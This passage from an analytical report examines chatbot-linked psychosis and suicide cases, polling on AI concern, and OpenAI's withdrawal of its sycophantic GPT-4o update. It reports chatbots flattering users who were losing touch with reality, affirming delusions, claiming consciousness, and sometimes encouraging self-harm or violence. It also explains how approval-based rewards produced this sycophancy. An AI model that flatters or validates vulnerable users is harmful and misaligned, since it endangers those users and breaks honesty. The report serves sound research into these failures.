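| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (explicit signs) | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, which also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign, so adding them would overstate the total. Each figure also covers only a single week. The number over a year must be larger, because different people go through a crisis in different weeks.

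OpenAI called the figures initial and warned that rare events are hard to count. If 7 in every 10,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detection system that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the others would flag about 10 people by mistake and at most 7 correctly. The system will also miss people who hide their distress or express it indirectly. OpenAI did not publish its error rates, so the true numbers could be well above or below the estimates.

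A more basic limit is that these counts include people who were in distress while using ChatGPT, whatever the reason. Many had turned to it because they were already unwell. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* describes an October 2025 survey of 1,805 American adults under 50, in which 35% said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. With use this common, a great many people in distress will be talking to chatbots even if chatbots aren't the cause.

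### What chat logs and personal reports contain

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected from people who came forward between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the affected people and half from relatives, partners and friends. Raters with clinical experience found signs of delusion in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. More than half mentioned social isolation, a third a broken relationship and a sixth a lost job.

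Of the people who wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with only 9% of the reports by relatives and friends. The form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier illness, so their reports alone could give the mistaken impression that nearly all of these people had been well.

In most reports that gave a date, the trouble began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update and gave ChatGPT memory across conversations. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the update alone can't explain harms that began in the summer. More people were also using chatbots by then, and the support group opened its survey in August, when people would have remembered recent events best. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as a preliminary signal, not evidence of causation.

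Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They used a language model to label the messages, then checked a sample by hand, along with every message the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. The chatbots flattered the user in more than 70% of their messages and implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21%. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

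Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. In response to the 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged violence only about a sixth of the time. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often they encouraged it, with 17% in one passage and a third in others.

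The researchers left out logs that contained no delusions, so the study cannot show how often long conversations with a chatbot end in delusions. They also had no logs from people who chatted just as much and stayed well, so it is unclear whether this amount of flattery is unusual or whether most users receive it without harm. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message, but the romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn to romance.

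### What medical records and surveys add

Medical records don't depend on people choosing to report harm. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. In records up to June 2025, the researchers found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health, most often by contributing to delusions. They also found 32 who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to learn about their condition or ease loneliness.

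In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) studied 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They identified 28 patients (0.013%) with a psychotic disorder whose symptoms had worsened through chatbot use. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 and had set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. Yet 17 of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis. These numbers suggest that chatbots are most dangerous to people who are just becoming ill and may not have a diagnosis.

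Both studies probably missed cases, because psychiatrists did not routinely ask about chatbots. Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimates, but the similarity means little because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users and messages in ordinary use. They also note that 24 of the 28 cases followed the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but that period covers more than half of the study, and chatbot use was growing throughout it.

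A further 28 Vanderbilt patients had delusions about AI but no record of chatbot use. People with psychosis have long built the technology of their day into their delusions, and Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients who thought an "influencing machine" controlled them. A delusion about a conscious chatbot may therefore be a familiar kind of delusion with new content. This explanation is less convincing when the chatbot has itself claimed to be conscious.

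Surveys can reach people who have never seen a psychiatrist, but they can't easily show whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 and compared those at higher risk of psychosis with the rest. The two groups were about equally likely to have tried generative AI. Among those who had, 22% of the higher-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the others, and the higher-risk group was also more likely to treat a chatbot as a friend or therapist. If vulnerable people use chatbots more heavily, psychosis will be more common among heavy users even if chatbots don't contribute to it.

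The same difficulty affects the larger surveys. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* covers 20,847 people and finds that the odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher among daily users of AI, but depression could easily be a reason for the use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a more direct result from a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, in which nearly 15% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This figure relies on the teenagers' own descriptions of conversations that the researchers did not see.

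Doctors treating a single patient can look for causes other than the chatbot, and they often find some. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They concluded that the chatbot was one of several factors and drugs were the more important cause. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, had not been sleeping and was intermittently confused, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes.

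### Suicides among a billion users if chatbots had no effect

Suicide is common enough that some users of any very widely used product will die by it. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, more than 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year. In a population of about 8.2 billion, that is roughly 9 in every 100,000. If a billion people used chatbots and the chatbots had no effect on them, about 88,000 users would still die by suicide each year, or about 240 a day. This is a rough estimate, because suicide rates vary with age, sex and country, and chatbot users are not a random sample of the world's population.

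If only one in 20 of those people talked to a chatbot about how they felt, there would be 4,400 such conversations a year. If the chatbot replied badly in a tenth of them, 440 families a year could find a shocking transcript after a death, even though this calculation assumes that chatbots caused none of the deaths. The publicly known cases number in the dozens, so their existence cannot show that chatbots have raised the number of suicides.

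The same arithmetic means that companies cannot use the small number of known cases as a defence. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among their users by 1%, they would cause about 880 additional deaths a year. Newspapers would never report most of these deaths, and they would be hard to see in national statistics, which often change by more than that from year to year. Chatbots may also prevent some suicides. If they prevented 1,760 and caused 880, the total would fall even though 880 people had died who would otherwise have lived.

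### What could settle the question

To measure the effect, researchers need to compare similar people who use chatbots differently. A randomised trial is the cleanest way to do this. Assigning people to a chatbot that researchers expect to harm them would be unethical, but a company could give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen group of users first and compare their outcomes with those of users who don't have it yet.

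To detect a 10% difference in suicides, such a trial would need about 19 million people in each group, followed for a year. This is a standard calculation that assumes 8.8 deaths per 100,000 people a year and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a few companies have that many users, and they would also need a lawful way to find out who had died. Emergency visits and psychiatric admissions are more common than suicides, so a study of those could be smaller.

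Researchers could also study events that have already happened. They could check whether psychiatric emergencies rose when OpenAI gave some users a new model or memory feature before others. They could use chat logs from before the illness began to compare patients in a first episode of psychosis with people who had similar risks but stayed well. They could also compare each patient's chatbot use just before the crisis with the same person's use a few months earlier, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people. This last comparison could mislead in cases of mania, because someone whose episode has already started may stop sleeping and spend all night talking to a chatbot.

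Nearly all of these studies need records that AI companies hold. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. Unless they do, those researchers will keep relying on people who volunteer their chat logs.

### Whether the transcripts answer the critics

Critics of the coverage object that suicide and psychosis almost never have a single cause. Illness, drugs, loneliness, bereavement, family conflict and trouble at school may all contribute, and a story about a sinister chatbot leaves most of these out. There is good evidence that the coverage does simplify. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) examined 71 news articles about 36 cases. Only four articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation, and 38 omitted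 the person's psychiatric history or left it unclear.

Journalists were more careful about claiming causation. Of the 61 articles that Chung and colleagues could classify, 33 used "alleged" to describe the chatbot's role and only five used "caused". But readers will probably still blame the chatbot if an article offers no other explanation. Lawsuits may also have shaped the coverage, because a complaint gives reporters a ready-made story with supporting documents.

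The best reply to the critics is that these cases often leave an unusual kind of evidence, a transcript of what the chatbot wrote, to whom and when. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles. By contrast, when a person dies after years of using social media, it is hard to reconstruct what influenced them. If a chatbot told a suicidal teenager not to confide in his mother, the other problems in his life don't change that or excuse it. A harm can have several necessary causes, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can be certain that some of them are ill.

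This reply shows how the chatbot behaved, but not what the behaviour caused. A transcript doesn't record what the person would have done otherwise, or what they were hearing from other people. Excerpts can also mislead. Raine's parents quote the messages that seem to encourage him, while OpenAI counts the ones that urged him to get help, and weighing the two requires the whole conversation. Helpful conversations seldom become public. Moore and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which a generative AI chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, compared with being on a waiting list. Harmful transcripts alone therefore can't show the overall effect of chatbots, though the trial doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot is safe for someone with delusions.

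### How strong the case is for the public, courts and scientists

The public can already attribute harm to chatbots fairly easily, because people can follow a conversation without training in statistics. Chung and colleagues found that 45 of the 61 articles gave the AI system's behaviour as the main cause, while eight gave the company or its design choices. This matters for the warning-shot hypothesis because the coverage gave readers at least the start of an explanation in which AI behaves badly, as well as one in which a business is careless.

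Courts face a narrower question than scientists do, because they can decide whether a chatbot contributed to one death without knowing its effect on a billion users. They can also order a company to hand over complete records. The evidence is strongest where a chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help, or supported a delusion, shortly before the harm, and weaker where the person had been ill for a long time and the chatbot's replies were mixed. In the shooting cases, a court may find it easier to judge what the company knew than whether the chatbot changed the attacker's mind.

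*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that existing evidence cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. But chat logs, medical records and doctors' case reports make it plausible that chatbots strengthen delusions that have already begun. There is much less evidence that they often cause psychosis in healthy people, and nobody has shown whether they raise or lower the number of suicides.

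The cases are a warning about the control of AI whether or not those questions are settled. The logs contain thousands of messages in which chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, went against OpenAI's instructions by flattering people who were losing touch with reality.

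## Whether the incidents raised public concern about AI

By late 2025, widely reported news stories had linked chatbots to particular deaths and delusions. If the warning-shot hypothesis is right, these cases should have made people more worried about AI in general. Americans did become more worried about AI between early 2025 and late 2026, but polls offer little evidence that the chatbot cases were the main reason.

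A poll can measure how worried people are, how much an issue matters to them compared with others, or which harm they have in mind, and these can differ a great deal. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Of the voters who expected extinction, only about one in 14 ranked AI that high, hardly more than among other voters. Choosing two issues is a strict test, since someone who fears AI may still worry more about rent, but worry that doesn't affect how people vote puts little pressure on legislators.

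### Surveys before and after August 2025

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, so that month is a natural dividing line for comparing survey answers. If the chatbot cases changed public opinion, answers to the same question should have changed more after that month than before it.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows little change in public concern about AI since 2023. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. The last two-point rise could easily be sampling error. However, the question doesn't measure how strong people's concern is,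 so someone who was mildly concerned in 2024 and is now frightened would give the same answer both times.

YouGov's polls show a large rise in concern about AI, but it came too early for the incidents to be the main cause. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 41% in April 2025 and 47% in late June. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens the same question around April 1, 2026, the figure was 46%. The increase from April to June 2025 coincided with the flattering GPT-4o update and the first press reports of delusions, which may have contributed to it. But with about 1,100 people in each poll, a six-point difference is only just larger than sampling error.

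Two other polls fit the hypothesis better. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, nearly back to the 40% of 2023. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points since April 2025. The Raine lawsuit and the seven suits of November 2025 fell between the two Quinnipiac polls, but so did much other news about AI, and two polls 11 months apart can't show when opinion moved.

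| What respondents said | Earlier results | Later result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | Pew Research Center |
| AI will affect society negatively | 34% (December 2024), 47% (June 2025) | 46% (April 2026) | YouGov |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) | 45% (April 2026) | YouGov |
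| AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Gallup |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | Bloomberg |

The polls may disagree partly because their questions are about different things. People who already thought AI was bad for society could have come to expect that it would also harm them personally, which would change their answers to Quinnipiac's question but not to YouGov's.

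A survey experiment could separate the effect of the incidents from that of other news. Researchers would show a random half of the respondents an account of a chatbot-related death and the other half an unrelated story, then ask everyone the same questions about AI. To test the warning-shot hypothesis, they would also need to ask about AI systems that have nothing to do with companionship, and to repeat all the questions some weeks later. The measured effect might still be smaller than the real one, because many respondents would already have heard about the cases.

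### Chatbots compared with jobs, deepfakes and data centres

In its April 2026 poll, YouGov asked how concerned people were about 15 possible results of AI. Worse mental health problems ranked 13th, with 43% "very concerned" and another 29% "somewhat concerned", so most people were concerned about them when asked. Deepfakes (fabricated video and audio) ranked first, with 63% "very concerned", followed by a decline in human oversight of decisions, with 57%. The exact ranking means little, because each person saw only 10 of the 15 items and job loss was just two points ahead of mental health, but the gap between deepfakes and mental health is too large to be chance.

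Some other items in the same poll are closer to what went wrong in the chatbot cases. On these, 53% were very concerned about AI manipulating human behaviour, 49% about people depending more on technology, and 47% about fewer face-to-face interactions. Between March and June 2025, concern had risen from 45% to 50% about dependence and from 41% to 46% about face-to-face contact. Both then stayed level through the lawsuits. The share of Americans with little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information didn't grow either. It was half in June 2025 and 45% in April 2026.

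People were more willing to blame companies than to rank chatbots as their top worry. YouGov asked who should be legally responsible if someone used an AI system to create content that encourages self-harm, and 74% named the company, alone or together with the user. The figure for defamatory content was 67%. The self-harm question doesn't quite fit the chatbot suicides, because it seems to be about a user who deliberately produces harmful material, whereas in those cases the user was the person harmed.

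Fear of job losses is the most obvious rival explanation for the growth in concern. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Gallup found a rise from 73% to 79% in a year. A junior employee can imagine losing work to AI without knowing anything about sycophancy or long conversations. Data centres have also given people a local reason to dislike AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres were prominent in major races before the midterm elections.

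A chatbot effect seems most likely among young adults, because they are close in age to many of the alleged victims. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, Gallup found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, the largest increase of any age group. The share who don't trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%. However, the share of young adults expecting job losses also rose, from 62% to 75%, and their overall opinion of AI had already worsened by nine points the year before. Semafor's *American Gen Zers are growing more uneasy about AI* (2026) quotes another Gallup report, which found that young people doubted AI would help them find accurate information or think carefully, but those doubts are more about usefulness than about suicides.

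Older worries about technology and children make the effect even harder to isolate. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 79% were concerned about its effect on children's development. A Gallup poll found that 32% of Americans saw big technology companies as the greatest future threat to the country. In response, an analyst quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans View Big Tech Proliferation As 'Threat To Human Flourishing' In US* mentioned harm to children "both from social media and now AI chatbots". If many people also group chatbots with social media, the chatbot cases confirmed an existing complaint about technology companies. That complaint can help pass a child-safety law, but it gives people no particular reason to worry about whether developers can control AI.

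### How a private conversation becomes a public issue

A harm can matter politically without changing the average poll answer, as long as enough influential people hear about it. Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, studies how this happens through an episode from September 2020. A Twitter user posted two long images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's cropping algorithm cut out Obama both times. Thousands of people saw the result, others repeated the test with their own pictures, and journalists put screenshots in their articles. Twitter then abandoned the algorithm.

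Shaffer Shane suggests that such "networked trouble" depends on posts and articles that spread the example to new audiences, a format that other people can copy, and a record of the algorithm's behaviour that looks harmful even out of context. The hypothesis comes from one case, but it fits the GPT-4o update of April 2025 well, because anyone could describe a foolish plan to ChatGPT, take a screenshot of the praise and post it.

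The deaths took much longer to become public than GPT-4o's sycophantic replies, which users could reproduce and post as screenshots. Adam Raine died in the same month as the GPT-4o update, but most people could not have heard of him until August 2025. The conversations were private until a family or a lawyer released them. Court complaints then put them on record, and parents could discuss them with reporters and legislators. Adam's father, Matthew Raine, and another parent, Megan Garcia, testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Press investigations, such as the one into Allan Brooks's conversation, also made cases public.

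Most AI incidents raise less public concern than the chatbot cases did. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 cases held in March 2025 by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built mainly from news reports. The cases averaged about five reports each, and the most heavily covered had 58. An identifiable culprit did not reliably lead to accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few or no formal responses, whereas deepfakes by unknown makers prompted the greatest demand for new laws. Tentative evidence also suggested that organisations received fuller responses than individual users. The database is a skewed sample, and most of the chatbot cases came later. Still, the findings suggest that a chatbot's transcript would not have been enough to raise public concern without families willing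 to sue and speak in public.

The records that spread most easily also simplify the incidents. Shaffer Shane points out that the tweets about cropping attributed the racism to the algorithm itself, although people had designed it and chosen to use it. Similarly, quoting a chatbot's message to a suicidal teenager presents the message as the problem, and readers can be appalled by it without learning anything about how the company trained the chatbot.

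### Whether attention faded between incidents

Public alarm about AI has faded before. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults polled by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. The figure was 43% in a smaller YouGov poll that November, and MarketingProfs reports that it had dropped to 36% by the end of 2024. AI became more capable over that period, so a lack of progress can't explain the drop. By April 2026, concern had risen back to 45%.

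Deaths caused by self-driving cars are a more direct comparison. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the bursts of media attention that follow such deaths as short-lived. It also warns against treating the number of reported incidents as a measure of danger, because that number can rise when a technology becomes more harmful, when more people use it, or when journalists become more interested. A change in the number of stories about chatbots is therefore weak evidence of a change in how harmful they are.

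Lawsuits over chatbot harms kept producing news through 2026, which helped these cases hold attention longer than a car crash would. Perhaps partly for this reason, people in polls were about as worried about AI's effect on society in April 2026 as in June 2025. This is some evidence against habituation, although we would also expect steady levels of worry if the cases had never affected people's answers. The worry also did not make AI a political priority. In Jain's survey, conducted nine months after the Raine lawsuit, only 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues.

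Public criticism of AI can grow without people changing their minds. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets from the two months after ChatGPT's launch. The discussion became more critical mainly because sceptics joined it late, while early enthusiasts largely kept their opinions. Similarly, chatbot harms may have drawn parents and child-safety campaigners who had never discussed AI into the debate, which would make it sound more alarmed even if existing participants' beliefs had not changed.

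### The surge of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). By the next day the post had 104 million views. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan.

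Polls in the following weeks found widespread fear. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This is higher than YouGov's 45% in April, but it doesn't show that concern rose, because YouGov asked about the end of the human race, which is a stronger idea than a possible threat to survival, and let people answer "not sure", which 18% did. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as Ortutay and Sanders report. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

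YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Since the national figure was about the same in April 2026 as in April 2023, at least part of the increase among liberals probably came after April 2026. Coxon's resignation may have contributed, but so may a July intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face, which had already drawn attention to AI systems acting dangerously.

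Chatbot harms do not appear to have contributed much to the surge. Coxon's accusation was about superintelligence, and the Quinnipiac University Poll linked its results to warnings about rogue AI agents. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. If anger about chatbots had driven the new alarm, that figure should have risen too. The political pattern doesn't easily fit that explanation either, because harm to children worries parents of both parties, while the growth in fear of extinction was among liberals. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may explain some of that difference, since it gave his supporters a reason to discount the warnings.

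It is harder to rule out that the incidents raised concern indirectly. California enacted Adam's Law two days after Coxon's post, so some people will have heard about a teenager's death and the risk of extinction in the same week. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who already believed these companies had ignored a danger to teenagers may have found it easier to believe an employee who accused them of ignoring a danger to everyone. But fear for jobs and anger about data centres could equally have made people more ready to believe Coxon.

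## How OpenAI released, withdrew and learned from the sycophantic GPT-4o update

Companies can respond to a failure long before it shows up in opinion polls. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, and in a detailed account on May 2, 2025, it made promises about how it would test and approve later models. Those promises matter more for the warning-shot hypothesis than the speed of the withdrawal does.

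### Improvements that combined badly

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. The April 2025 update combined changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

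OpenAI gave the most detail about a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

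### A worked example with invented scores

OpenAI did not publish its scores or their weights, so the following numbers are made up. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.9 on approval. If *w* is approval's share of the total weight, the primary signal has the remaining 1 − *w*, and the combined scores are:

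- Candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- Flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering reply wins when 0.6 + 0.3*w* is greater than 0.8 − 0.4*w*, which happens once *w* passes 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

| Approval's share of the weight | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.645 | Candid |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.69 | Flattering |
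| 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.735 | Flattering |

The example also shows how two changes that are harmless on their own can do damage together. Suppose each adds 0.15 to approval's share. An engineer who tests either change alone will find that the candid reply still scores well above the flattering one. With both changes, the flattering reply scores 0.01 higher. Even a difference that small can matter, because each of many training rounds makes the higher-scoring reply a little more likely. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model, so in practice flattery would become more common gradually.

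### Why nobody stopped the launch

OpenAI's checks before releasing the update included offline evaluations, which generally looked good. In these, a model answers a fixed set of prompts on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and some also cover personality. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users seeking help with direct harm. OpenAI measured deception mainly to track progress, and a bad result would not have directly blocked a release.

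The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of people on the old one. The users who got the new model liked it. This was weaker evidence of improvement than it seemed, because training had just pushed the model towards replies that win approval, so the test was likely to go well whether the replies had become more helpful or only more flattering. In the worked example, approval rises from 0.4 to 0.9, and someone who looked only at that would conclude that the model had improved.

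Finally, experienced staff talked to the model at length, a step that OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had no test that could confirm or dismiss this objection, and it could reasonably have built one before the launch. Still, the right choice was harder to see at the time than in hindsight, and a company that delayed every launch over a vague objection would release very little.

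### A quick withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users were to follow later on April 29.

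OpenAI's first explanation was brief and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin" but was delighted with the longer account of May 2, which he compared to a good engineering post-mortem of a service failure. The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had raised a more basic concern with Fortune (2025), that the company had trained and released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

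The withdrawal supports one part of the case for iterative deployment, since OpenAI noticed and corrected the failure soon after release. However, the rollback did not make GPT-4o safe, because some of the most serious alleged harms involved versions that the company considered good enough to keep in use. Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the faulty update, and Allan Brooks's delusion developed in May, after OpenAI had restored the old version.

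### What became of the promises

Several of OpenAI's promises are specific enough to check against what it did next. The main evidence is in its system cards, the reports a developer publishes about how it tested a model.

| Promise of May 2025 | Later record |
|---|---|
| Treat behaviour problems, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch | OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 despite slightly worse results on some behaviour tests, but shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 |
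| Make sycophancy evaluations part of the release process | The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reports sycophancy tests, while the GPT-5.1 addendum does not discuss sycophancy |
| In some cases, add an "alpha" phase that interested users can join before launch | The GPT-5.1 addendum describes A/B tests but no opt-in phase |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | The GPT-5.1 addendum openly lists the areas where the new models did worse |

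OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that the company changed its training as well as its tests. OpenAI rated replies in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the ratings as a reward signal. On an offline test, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o.

Adding a signal for candour to the worked example shows why this could help. The primary signal now has 50% of the weight, approval 30% and candour 20%. If the candid reply scores 0.9 for candour and the flattering one 0.1, their totals are 0.70 and 0.59, so the candid reply wins again. But if a subtler flattering reply is wrongly given 0.8 for candour, its total is 0.73 and it beats the candid reply. This reward discourages the flattery that the scoring system detects, but may leave flattery that users also find harder to recognise. If OpenAI used a similar scoring system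 to test the finished model, the test could miss the same replies.

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced two more sets of test conversations, one on unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and one on users who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. By November, both were part of its standard pre-release safety review. The Raine lawsuit of August 2025 may have sped up this work but didn't start it, because the GPT-5 system card had described work on evaluating emotional dependency almost three weeks earlier.

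OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on the new tests for both mental health and emotional reliance. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at more length before it answers, improved on mental health but also did slightly worse on emotional reliance. Early measurements from real use were more favourable overall. On emotional reliance, they showed that Thinking had clearly improved but Instant might have got worse. OpenAI released both models and said it would investigate further.

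This doesn't clearly break the May 2025 promise. The offline tests used unusually difficult conversations, and GPT-5.1 Instant still did better on them than the August 15 version. OpenAI had also never said how large a decline would stop a launch. But it had committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements, even when A/B tests looked good, and results on some of those measurements had now worsened. The addendum gives no pass mark for these tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the models passed or whether the result could have blocked the release.

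The openness of the November addendum is itself an improvement on April 2025, when users had to discover the change in GPT-4o's behaviour themselves. Anyone who read the addendum could learn that the new models might encourage emotional reliance slightly more than the ones they replaced.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

The launch of GPT-5 also showed that users can push a company towards the behaviour it is trying to reduce. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from most users' menus. Many users protested on Reddit and X, and some described the change as losing a friend. Sam Altman said the next day that paying subscribers could have the old model back, and within a week it had returned to their menus. On August 15, OpenAI announced a "warmer" GPT-5 that would use small touches such as "Good question", and said its internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy.

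GPT-4o remained available to subscribers for another six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could have been several hundred thousand people.

These users missed a different version of GPT-4o from the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and their attachment to it was not always a sign of harm. Some people preferred its writing, and most people dislike losing a familiar tool without notice. Removing it abruptly could also distress people who depended on it, which is a reason to retire it gradually. But OpenAI restored it only for paying customers, which fits a worry about cancelled subscriptions better than one about dependent users.

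The protest exposes a weakness in the warning-shot hypothesis's reliance on public reaction. People complain about clumsy flattery, but when flattery feels like friendship, they may complain about losing it. User ratings helped cause the April failure, and user complaints then helped OpenAI notice it. Four months later, other complaints persuaded OpenAI to bring back a model that had scored almost three times as sycophantic as its replacement on the company's own test.

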